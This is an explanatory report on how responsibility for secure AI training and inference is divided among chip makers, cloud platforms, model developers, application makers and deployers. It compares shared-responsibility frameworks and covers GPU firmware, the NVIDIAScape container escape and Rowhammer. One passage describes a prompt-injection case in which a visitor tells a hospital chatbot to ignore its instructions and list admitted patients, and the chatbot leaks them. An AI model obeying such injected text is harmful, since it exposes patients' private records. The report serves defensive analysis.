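# How responsibility for safe AI training and inference is divided between chip makers, cloud platforms and model developers

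## Who does what when an AI model is trained and used?

Training and running an advanced AI model usually takes several companies. A chip maker designs accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A cloud platform owns or runs data centres and rents out computing power or ready-hosted models. A model developer trains the model and decides how it should behave. Other companies build applications on the model, and organisations such as hospitals and banks use those applications. If patient records leak, or a chatbot gives a doctor a wrong dose, the cause may lie in one company's work or in how several companies' products interact. No single document sets out which company was responsible for preventing it.

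Many more organisations are involved than these. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used over 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. That count is rough, because a language model extracted the relationships and private deals don't appear in public documents. It falls to about 4,500 when the researchers exclude organisations that hardly appear. But the paper's description of the supply chain as a network is plausible. In this network, a company supplies one organisation and buys from another, and sometimes does both with the same one.

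### One request, layer by layer

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) discusses a hospital negotiating a contract for a chatbot to advise its doctors. In one possible supply chain for this chatbot, the hospital buys the application from a software company. The application sends patient records to a model that a separate developer trained. The developer runs the model on accelerators rented from a cloud platform, which bought them from a chip maker.

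The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. The software company also fits this definition, and statutes differ in how they distinguish providers from deployers. Inference is running a trained model to produce an output, and whoever runs the model is the inference host. Here that is the model developer, but it would be the cloud platform if the application reached the same model through the platform's hosted service.

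Now a doctor asks the chatbot to summarise a patient's recent admissions. The application fetches the records from the hospital's database and combines them with the doctor's question and a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the doctor does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can change the model's behaviour by adding its own prompt, and the others will often not know. The application may also pass the text through a guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions.

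The text then travels, normally encrypted, to the data centre. The cloud platform supplies the power, cooling, network and physical security, and its software isolates the customers who share its machines from one another. The developer's serving software receives the text, splits it into tokens (short pieces of words, each with its own number), groups the request with others that arrive at about the same time, and sends the batch to accelerators that already hold the model.

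The chip maker's own code connects the serving software to the chip. Firmware, the lowest-level code, starts and controls the chip. Drivers let the operating system send work to it. Programming tools such as Nvidia's CUDA turn the model's operations into instructions that the specific chip can execute. The chip then combines the numbers that represent the text with the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training, to produce a score for every possible next token. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this several hundred times for a page-long answer.

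Throughout this process, the patient's record and the model's weights are both in the accelerator's memory, in a building that neither the hospital nor the developer owns. The record is highly sensitive, and anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is among the developer's most valuable property.

The finished text goes back through the application to the doctor, who decides what to do with it. If the chatbot could also order a blood test or book a scan, it would be an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Sheh and Geappen say the company that configures the application should decide which systems the agent may access, and suggest that the hospital insist on a list of permitted data sources.

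### The same layers in a training run

In training, the model developer is the cloud platform's customer, and the hospital is not involved. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) follows a model from data preparation through development to deployment and maintenance. Data preparation already involves outsiders, because a very large dataset is often only a list of links to pages that other companies host and other people wrote. The hosts and writers may not know that their pages are included.

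The developer's training program feeds this material to a large group of accelerators. They compute the model's prediction, measure its error against the actual text, and calculate how to change each weight to reduce that error. In the simplest form, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Usually, each accelerator processes a share of the data, and the results are pooled after every step. A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting a problem, which engineers call silent data corruption. The pooled update then carries that number into the weights that every other chip uses.

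After training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour, tests it and may invite a third-party evaluation, in which an organisation that did not build the model tests or audits it. The model often changes again when it is deployed. Smith and Ingram describe quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and may slightly reduce accuracy. When an outside inference host quantises the model, the doctor uses a slightly different version from the one the developer tested.

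### Why "the provider" is rarely one party

Sheh and Geappen divide the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and they identify four roles within infrastructure alone. One is the "infrastructure developer", which builds the machinery and is a different party from the model developer. A hospital's lawyer might reasonably want a contract that says "the provider shall keep the infrastructure secure", but that wording doesn't specify which of the four roles "the provider" covers.

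| Infrastructure role | What it covers | Who holds it in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Selects and uses the infrastructure, for instance to make a model available | The model developer |
| Host | Makes the infrastructure available | The cloud platform |
| Integrator | Sets up the host infrastructure | The cloud platform's engineers, or a contractor |
| Developer | Creates hardware, operating systems, platforms such as CUDA, networking, storage, security and monitoring | The chip maker and a number of other suppliers |

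The software company that signed the hospital's contract is not in the right-hand column. It can promise secure infrastructure, but it has to get that security from the model developer. The developer gets it from the cloud platform, which depends on the chip maker for firmware. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly notes that when model providers rent from a cloud, the cloud's own division of duties applies to them as customers.

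Sheh and Geappen stress that organizations may share a role or hold several at once. For example, a hospital that installs a self-contained AI appliance on its own premises becomes both infrastructure user and infrastructure host, which makes it responsible for physical security as well.

### Companies that hold several roles

Google is the clearest example of one company holding several roles. It designs processors with Broadcom, rents out computing through Google Cloud, and trains the Gemini models. When it serves Gemini on its own chips in its own data centre, it is chip maker, cloud platform, model developer and inference host at once. The hospital then has fewer companies to question, but there is no separate cloud platform with a commercial reason to check the chip maker's assurances. Amazon similarly designs Trainium chips, runs Amazon Web Services and develops its own models.

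Nvidia started in hardware and now also trains models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* traces the company's expansion from accelerators to servers and then to data-centre-sized platforms. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super, a model for coding and office work by agents, in early 2027. In September 2026, its chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the platform where much of the industry shares its open models, for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang said Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, over 500 of them Nvidia's, and promised that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

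Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In early December Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Antitrust officials at the US Justice Department have been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which AI models reach their users, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The same article describes Nvidia as a backer of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest model developers.

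Nvidia's responsibilities depend on its role. As a chip maker, it owes its customers sound firmware. As a model developer, it has to consider what Nemotron does when an agent goes wrong. If the purchase closes, it will also own a library of files that strangers upload, which brings a different kind of responsibility. Smith and Ingram recount that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding some a year later.

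### What "safe" can mean

A chip maker and a model developer may mean quite different things when they call their products safe. The chip maker usually means that the hardware and the model's weights are secure: nobody has tampered with the firmware, other customers sharing the hardware cannot read the memory, and nobody can steal the model. One tool for this is attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of what hardware and software is running that a remote party can check.

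The hospital cares at least as much about keeping its patients' data private, and a secure machine does not guarantee that. An inference host can store every prompt in a secure log and train its next model on it, if the contract allows. ISACA advises platforms whose upstream provider trains on user data to tell their customers and give them a clear way to opt out. Confidential computing addresses part of the problem by processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It does not protect records that the application copies elsewhere.

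Model developers tend to use "safe" to mean that the model behaves as intended. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital chatbot that normally uses a specialised medical model for certain inputs, but silently falls back to a generic one when that model is unavailable. Doctors are then relying on a system with different abilities from the one they know, even though nobody has broken in and no records have leaked. They propose forbidding the silent switch and having the chatbot show clearly when it is running without the medical model. Even a model that does what its developer intends may be a poor fit for a hospital, because the developer may never have considered hospitals.

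These kinds of safety affect one another. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its guardrails, and silent data corruption can make an answer wrong even when nobody has attacked the chip. Still, each kind requires different work from different companies. For example, a chip maker has a lot of influence over whether data leaks from memory, but very little over the quality of a model's medical advice.

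### What "responsible" can mean

In much of the argument between these companies, each side means something different by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish between causing an event, holding a role with tasks and duties, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible.

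When companies share a machine, one firm often does a task while another answers for it, so responsibility in the sense of a role has to be split into these two parts. For example, a contractor may install the firmware updates while the cloud platform remains the accountable party, meaning the one party that must answer for a task even if others carry it out. Any failure raises separate questions about who did the task, who answers for it, who is legally liable and who is morally to blame.

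Suppose the medical model goes down, the chatbot silently switches to the generic model, which misreads a record, and a doctor who trusts the summary prescribes the wrong drug. A contractor's engineer configured the switch. The software company answers for that work because it promised the hospital a working product. A court might still hold the hospital liable to the patient, even if the hospital can later recover money from its suppliers. Most of the moral blame could belong to a manager who knew about the silent switch and left it on to avoid complaints about outages.

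Causation alone does not settle who is responsible. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The outage, the setting, the misreading and the doctor's trust all meet that definition. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition for both liability and moral responsibility, which looks too strict for liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same senses of responsibility to safety-critical systems, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The model itself cannot be blamed. In Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can have tasks but, unlike a company, cannot bear duties or liability.

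"Accountable" is an especially ambiguous word. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), treats "who is answerable for this?" as a question of moral responsibility. In a contract between a cloud platform and its customer, the accountable party is the one listed beside the task, even if nobody has behaved badly.

Porter and colleagues say that a role assigned to an actor should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the actor's means, and compatible with the actor's other duties. A contract that made a hospital responsible for the integrity of accelerator firmware would not be achievable, because the hospital has no access to the firmware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly concludes, from a legal perspective, that recording a downstream company as owner of the deployed system does not by itself make that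 company responsible for layers it cannot control.

Control alone is not quite enough to divide responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would also weigh each actor's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm. The hospital example looks weakest on knowledge. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and sometimes they do not know they have created a risk. Other risks arise only in combination, so even an honest supplier has nothing to disclose. For example, the developer's system prompt and the software company's may each make sense alone but contradict each other in use.

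More ordinary failures are easier to fix. *What's my role?* lists responsibilities that nobody assigned, that two parties hold, or that nobody told the responsible party about. A firmware update can go wrong in any of these ways. For example, the cloud platform may wait for the developer to schedule the downtime while the developer assumes the platform handles updates. Cloud platforms publish shared-responsibility models largely to prevent such misunderstandings. These are tables showing which security tasks fall to the provider and which to the customer.

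## How do published frameworks divide the work?

Shared-responsibility tables began with ordinary cloud computing. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) handles security "of" the cloud and leaves security "in" the cloud to the customer. For example, a hospital might rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but runs on a server that other customers may share. AWS secures the building, the hardware and the software that splits the server into virtual machines. The hospital updates its operating system, configures the firewall that AWS supplies and manages its applications.

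AWS uses "shared" narrowly, for tasks where AWS and its customer do the same kind of work on different things. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure while a hospital using AWS patches its own operating system, and each trains its own staff. Only one of them is therefore responsible for any particular missed patch. Later authors use "shared" more loosely.

How much the customer has to do depends on what it buys. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sets out the usual steps:

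| What the customer buys | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines (infrastructure as a service, IaaS) | Data centre, network hardware, host machines | Operating systems, applications, its own network settings, data |
| A managed platform (platform as a service, PaaS) | All of that, plus the operating system and runtime environment | Application code and its configuration, access, data |
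| Finished software (software as a service, SaaS) | The whole application and everything beneath it | Who may use it, data, account-wide settings |

The customer always remains responsible for its data, its user accounts, the devices its staff use and the settings it chooses. If a nurse's password leaks, the hospital has to deal with the leak even if it bought finished software.

### Microsoft's version for AI

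Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The AI platform layer contains the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The AI application layer is the product built on the model, with its plugins and data connections. The AI usage layer covers how people use the product and the policies and training that guide them. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

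Who is responsible again depends on the product. For Copilot, its finished assistant, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application stack, including the model and its safety systems. For Azure AI, a managed platform, it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. A customer that builds its own model on rented Azure machines has to secure that model itself, according to a Microsoft e-book. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these require the least expertise. That is sensible advice for most hospitals, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving it.

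Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign. In this attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model reads, and the model follows them. Microsoft lists it among the risks that customers need to address, through input checks, access controls and monitoring. But it also says that the platform needs a safety system to filter harmful inputs, and it builds such filters into its own services. It may therefore be unclear whether the customer or the platform is responsible for an attack that gets past both sets of defenses.

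Microsoft's "AI platform" layer also combines two businesses, supplying the machines and supplying the model. The scheme is clear enough when Microsoft does both. It is less clear when separate companies do, as in the hospital example, because both companies belong in the same layer.

Some AI vendors seem to define their own responsibility narrowly. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that researchers at its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools, and that vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection and browser flaws as out of scope. The article doesn't name the vendors or give the number of reports, so it is weak evidence of how common this response is, but it does describe the kind of dispute that a good table of responsibilities should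 prevent.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, works in much finer detail. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains. A control objective is a specific thing an organisation should do, such as validating a model's inputs. For each one, the matrix records who owns it, which stage of the AI lifecycle it applies to and which threats it concerns. One domain, with 13 controls, covers model security, including the protection of model weights.

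The matrix has five roles:

- The cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure.
- The model provider develops the model.
- The orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that connects models to a business's systems.
- The application provider builds the product.
- The AI customer uses it.

This separates the cloud platform from the model developer, which Microsoft's three layers do not. There is no role for the chip maker.

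The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) describes how an auditor can check the controls. The steps for input validation include confirming that the cloud platform's filters are active, that they detect or reject adversarial inputs, and that the platform regularly attacks its own system to test them. So the Alliance expects cloud platforms to do some of the work against prompt injection that Microsoft assigns to customers. A company can assess itself with a 320-question form and publish the result, or go further and have an outside auditor certify it.

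Following the matrix is not the same as complying with the law. By Bregkou's count, 85 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart in the EU AI Act, and another 112 match it only in part. She explains that the Act covers matters such as transparency and human oversight but does not prescribe infrastructure security.

This arrangement is harder to apply to agents, because an agent can pass work to another agent, remember things between sessions and use other companies' tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) therefore extends the five roles to a ten-layer description of an agent system. It also introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. If the hospital were the Agent Owner of an agent that booked scans, a patient would know whom to complain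 to. The hospital would also be responsible for mistakes that began inside a model it cannot inspect, and it would need contracts that let it recover the cost.

### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most direct attempt to name a single answerable party. The Coalition is an industry body, and its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers and eight "personas", or types of actor.

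| Layer | What it covers | Personas | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | Regulation, policy, staff training | AI system users; AI system governance | The doctors; the hospital's managers |
| AI Information | Data, and who or what may use it | Data provider | The hospital, for its patient records |
| AI Application | The product built on the model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | The software company |
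| AI Platform | Computing power and the running of models | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | The cloud platform; the model developer, as inference host |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, model design, testing | Model provider | The model developer |

The agentic platform and framework provider supplies the software that lets a model plan its work and use tools, and it appears in two layers. The hospital's chatbot would need this provider only if it became an agent.

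The framework's main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Robert Chuvala, a blogger who has tried to apply it, reads this to mean that "shared" is never a valid final answer (*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, 2026). Several companies may still work on the same activity. The Coalition's detailed matrices mark each type of company as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved, where "responsible" roughly means doing the work. For example, the cloud platform is responsible for identity and access management, and the hospital is accountable for it.

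In keeping with the principle, each of the 17 rows across the detailed matrices has one accountable party. The organisation that uses the AI is accountable for seven, including staff training and the detection of unapproved AI tools. The application developer is accountable for four, and the suppliers of models and AI services for five. The cloud platform is accountable for only one, "AI compute infrastructure".

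Some of these assignments are odd. For content filtering and moderation, the model developer is accountable and the organisation using the product is responsible. In the hospital example, the developer would answer for filtering done by a hospital it has no contract with.

### A chatbot exposes patient records

The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates the framework with a customer-facing chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection. Suppose the hospital opens its chatbot to patients through its website. A visitor types a message telling the model to ignore its standing instructions and list everyone admitted that week. The guardrails fail to block the message, and the chatbot displays the list.

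The model developer is responsible for how susceptible the base model is to such instructions. It must also document known weaknesses in the model card, a published description of what a model can do and where it fails. Because this developer also runs the model, it takes on the duties of the "AI model serving" persona, which include checking inputs and monitoring outputs for unintended disclosures.

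The cloud platform is responsible for isolating its customers, so that an attacker who manipulates one customer's chatbot cannot reach another customer's data. In this case the isolation held, so the platform has nothing to repair.

The software company is in a worse position because it is responsible for the application's guardrails, input checks and controls on what data the chatbot can reach. It gave the chatbot access to every patient's record, although a patient using the website needed only their own. Better access controls would have prevented the leak even if the model had obeyed the visitor.

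The hospital is responsible for classifying the records as sensitive, deciding which of them the chatbot could use, and having a plan for incidents. If a manager told the software company to connect the whole database, the hospital has its own mistake to correct.

The framework produces a list of repairs for each company. The list is more useful to an engineer trying to close the leak than an argument about whose fault it was, but it is less useful to a patient who wants compensation, because the framework doesn't rank the failures.

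The software company and the model developer also both have to check inputs, and the framework does not specify whose check should have caught this message. It is unclear, too, what being accountable for a model's "susceptibility" requires. A developer whose model card warns about prompt injection might say that it has done its part, while the software company could reply that a warning does not make the model any safer.

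The division is less clear if the malicious instruction arrives in a referral letter that the application retrieves from the hospital's files. In a separate table for the kinds of text that go into a prompt, the Coalition makes the application developer responsible for retrieved documents in finished software, but lists that responsibility as "shared" on a managed platform. The hospital has bought finished software, but the software company gets its model through something closer to a managed platform. The software company is therefore responsible to the hospital for a letter the hospital filed, and may claim that its own supplier shares that responsibility.

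The framework fits a chatbot that leaks records better than one that gives a wrong dose. The Coalition's stated scope excludes safety, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and consumer privacy. However, one matrix row makes the model developer accountable for "Model Safety & Security Systems", and the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) promotes the framework using the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a passenger about fares. A hospital should probably use the framework as a guide to security and look elsewhere for guidance on the quality of medical advice.

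### When agents act on their own

The Coalition for Secure AI grades agents by autonomy, from L0, where they only provide information, to L5, where they make decisions across several domains and people review those decisions afterwards. As autonomy rises, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves away from the user.

| Level | How the agent works | Who answers for its behaviour | A hospital case |
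|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Gives information, or takes single steps that a person starts | The user or the organisation | Summarises a record when a doctor asks |
| L2–L3 | Carries out plans that a person approves, or works while a person monitors it | The application developer | Drafts a blood-test order and sends it once a doctor approves |
| L4–L5 | Works alone, while people handle exceptions or review the results later | The application developer and the agentic provider, sharing accountability | Orders routine tests and books scans overnight |

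The shift in accountability at L2 is debatable. A doctor still approves every order, but the software company, which has to build the approval process, becomes accountable. That seems fair if the approval screen hides something important, but less fair if the doctor approves fifty orders without reading them.

At L4 and L5 the framework departs from its own principle by naming two accountable parties for the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent books a scan with an injected dye for a patient whose kidneys cannot tolerate it. The agentic provider's software lost the warning when one agent handed the task to another, and the software company's guardrail did not check for it. The hospital remains accountable for the limits it set and for its procedures for stepping in.

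The Coalition could defend this by dividing "behaviour" into smaller activities, as it does in its example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts. There, the agentic provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, and the application developer is responsible for the guardrails. Such a division would be "shared" in AWS's narrow sense and would satisfy the principle. But the Coalition does not make this division in its text on autonomy levels. For L5, it advises organisations to demand accountability clauses in their contracts with agentic providers. The Cloud Security Alliance's single Agent Owner is clearer, though harsher on the hospital.

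The Coalition is more precise about the evidence an organisation should collect. For agents at L4 and L5, the organisation needs to test the shutdown switch every month or after each deployment and keep full logs of the agents' actions. For L5 agents, it also needs to run exercises at least quarterly in which testers attack the limits on the agents' decisions.

### Errors in the summary matrix

The framework's summary matrix, which many readers will go to first, compares the five layers across four ways of buying AI. It is unreliable because seven of its 20 combinations contain a contradiction. In all 20, the provider's entry is "Provider-managed", which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. But in seven, the customer's entry is "Customer-owned", which the legend defines as full accountability for the customer and no default controls from the provider. Those seven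 are all five layers for rented infrastructure and the business layer for both kinds of managed platform.

The contradiction in the summary looks like a drafting error. The appendix gives a workable division for rented infrastructure, in which the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer manages the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring. However, a contract that copied the summary would still contain the contradiction.

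### No persona for the chip maker

The chip maker is not one of the eight personas, so the matrix has no column for it. An Intel employee is a named contributor, so the omission is unlikely to come from ignorance of the hardware business. In the row for "AI compute infrastructure", the cloud platform is accountable, with support from the model developer, agentic provider and application developer. The hospital is not involved.

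One argument for this arrangement is that the cloud platform chooses and buys the accelerators and installs their updates. Its customers have no contract with the chip maker and cannot tell a firmware fault from a badly configured server. If the platform is accountable, they have one company to call, and that company can pursue its supplier. AWS likewise includes hardware in its own responsibilities, and *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog by Oracle staff, assigns the physical security of GPUs to the cloud provider.

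The framework's division of work causes problems when the cloud platform cannot make a repair itself. If a firmware flaw lets one tenant read another's memory, the platform can take machines out of service or stop tenants from sharing them, but it generally has to wait for the chip maker to write the fix. The chip maker also decides how soon to disclose the flaw and how long to support an old chip. The framework places no duty on chip makers on either point, though it requires model developers to publish vulnerability disclosures.

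A hospital that runs a self-contained AI appliance on its own premises is in a worse position. The AI platform provider persona includes an organisation's internal infrastructure team, so the hospital would be accountable for compute infrastructure, including firmware, with far less technical knowledge and bargaining power than a cloud platform. Adding the chip maker as a ninth persona, accountable for firmware integrity and for disclosing flaws, would fix most of this without changing the rest of the framework.

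### Consequences and uptake

The Coalition for Secure AI states that the framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties. It leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and internal policy, and tells organisations to cover them in the contract at each boundary between layers. This reply is partly fair, since a voluntary document for companies in many countries could hardly set damages, and the cloud platforms' own tables don't either. Lawyers can still attach the framework's list of duties to a contract, and its implementation plan calls for organisations to update their vendor contracts this way.

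But a contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. A chip maker's promise about firmware protects the hospital only if every contract in the chain between them repeats it. If one contract is weaker, a company in the middle has to pay for a fault it did not cause and cannot pass on the cost.

The frameworks also differ in how they expect companies to prove they have done their work. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes a rival framework with four layers and would require audit evidence each time responsibility passes from one company to the next. This requirement is based on SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls. The Coalition goes some way towards this by asking model developers for model cards and the results of adversarial tests, and cloud platforms for SOC 2 reports and deadlines for handling incidents.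 The Cloud Security Alliance goes further, because it already offers certification by outside auditors.

There is little public evidence that anyone has adopted the Coalition's framework, and most signs of interest come from people close to the project. Chuvala published his mapping of Anthropic's services as an outsider in June 2026, and described it as a piece that nobody had yet written. At that time, mappings for individual providers were still on the roadmap of the framework's companion website. Bill Stout, one of the framework's editors, hosts *CoSAI Wizards*, an online tool for exploring the framework, on his GitHub page. The tool uses a draft from before version 1.0. The Coalition also runs a standing group on the subject.

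Employees of Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed the framework, but the Coalition says it does not necessarily represent the views of reviewers or their organisations. It is not a formal standard. Companies seldom publish the responsibility tables in their contracts, so some may be using the framework without saying so.

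## What must a chip maker secure, and where does its duty stop?

The published frameworks give the chip maker little or no responsibility, but several protections can come only from the chip's designer. A cloud platform can guard the building and a model developer can encrypt its files, but neither can put a secret key inside a finished accelerator, sign its firmware or redesign its memory.

### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

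During manufacture, the chip maker stores a secret key in each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can check that a signature came from that chip. Engineers call the secret key a hardware root of trust because later checks depend on it.

The maker's work on these keys continues after the sale. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for securing memory modules, describes a similar arrangement. The memory manufacturer embeds a key pair, and either the manufacturer or a third party vouches for the certificates. The processor periodically checks those certificates against a revocation list, which only helps if somebody updates the list when keys leak.

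The chip maker signs firmware with a different key, which it keeps secret. When the chip powers up, a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on. The signature proves who released the firmware, but not that the firmware is sound. An old version with a serious flaw still has a valid signature after the maker releases a fix, so the maker also needs a way to stop chips from accepting old versions.

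Attestation lets a distant customer check the result:

1. The customer sends the chip a random number, *n*.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint, *m*, of the firmware it loaded, and returns *m* and *n* with a signature made using its secret key.
3. The customer checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that *n* is the number it sent, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
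4. The customer compares *m* with the fingerprint that the chip maker has published for the current firmware.

In the hospital example, the model developer could do this before loading its weights onto a rented accelerator. The last step depends on the chip maker publishing the right fingerprints and withdrawing those of flawed versions.

Once the machine is running, the chip maker's software keeps each customer's programs out of other customers' memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia GPUs. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, assigns memory to each program. It records the assignments in page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory, and a unit in the GPU enforces them. The cloud platform may install the driver, but Nvidia writes it and has to supply the patches.

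Memory has two further protections. Encryption scrambles data before it leaves the processor, so that someone who taps the connection to the memory cannot simply read it. Error correction, usually called ECC, stores extra bits that reveal when a stored bit has changed. Nvidia does not publish its ECC method, but Lin, Qu and colleagues worked out much of it in *GPUThor* (2026) for the A6000, a workstation GPU that clouds also rent out. Each 16 bytes of data has one check byte, which is enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, and the circuit then changes a correct bit and reports a successful correction.

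### Flaws in Nvidia's software

Many AI services run customers' programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the operating system keeps it apart from other containers on the same machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects these containers to the GPU. Part of the toolkit must run with full administrative rights on the host machine, so a mistake there can do serious damage.

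Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a mistake, which the cloud-security company found in 2025. The privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from inside the customer's container, and Wiz showed that a malicious container could use them to take full control of the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), listed data tampering and information disclosure among the possible consequences. In 2024, Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit that also allowed full control of the host.

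The danger is greatest where a cloud platform lets customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. An attacker who controls the host can read or change the data and models of every other customer on it. If the hospital's model developer used such a service, this kind of attack would expose the developer's weights and the patients' records, even though the developer, the software company and the hospital had done nothing wrong.

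Nvidia had to repair the code, which it did in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Every earlier version had the flaw, although those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. The flaw also affected Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit, so anyone who checked only for the toolkit could have missed some machines. For machines that could not be upgraded immediately, Nvidia explained how to switch off the faulty feature.

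The cloud platforms also bear some responsibility for how far an attacker could get. Wiz argues that containers are not a strong security barrier, and that a service with many customers needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escaped the container would still have had to break out of that machine. Wiz sells cloud-security products, so it benefits when people worry about this, but it had already used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

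### One patch, from report to customer

The 2025 toolkit flaw is a useful case because the early dates are public.

| Date | What happened | Who had to act next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2025 | Wiz reported the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest | Nvidia |
| 5 June 2025 | Zero Day Initiative's date for the report to Nvidia | Nvidia |
| 15 July 2025 | Nvidia published its security bulletin | Cloud platforms, and customers who manage their own GPU machines |
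| 17 July 2025 | Wiz published the technical details | The same operators, with less time |
| 21 July 2025 | Zero Day Initiative published its advisory | The same operators |
| No date in either timeline | Cloud platforms installed the fix | Customers with their own installations |
| No date in either timeline | Customers updated their own installations | Nobody |

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives a later report date than Wiz does, probably because the formal report followed the contest. Nvidia took 40 days to publish its bulletin by Zero Day Initiative's date, or 59 by Wiz's. During that time, cloud platforms had no public warning of this flaw and could rely only on any other barriers they had already put between customers.

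Wiz published a working demonstration two days after the bulletin. This helped operators test their machines but also helped attackers, and a platform that installs updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 18 July, three days after the bulletin, according to the official vulnerability record in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). That was too early to rule out later attacks.

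The cloud platform's role is the hardest to see from outside. A customer of a hosted service usually cannot inspect the host's software, so it has to ask the platform whether it has installed the patch. A customer that rents a whole virtual machine may have installed the toolkit itself, in which case it is also responsible for installing the update. A customer that moves from the hosted service to rented machines may not notice that it has taken on this responsibility.

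The model developer can also delay a security update, for example because it has tested its serving software with one version of the toolkit and doesn't want to change anything before a product launch. The hospital's records would then still be on a vulnerable machine, even if Nvidia and the cloud platform had both done their work. The hospital probably doesn't know that the toolkit exists, so its contract would need to set a deadline for security updates without naming every component.

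### Memory errors that a program can cause

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a grid of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of the grid so often that charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. The attacker only has to run a program on the same chip and doesn't need direct access to the victim's data.

Researchers had known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a discrete GPU. The attack caused eight bit flips in the four memory banks, or sections, tested on an A6000. The same methods caused none on a data-centre A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

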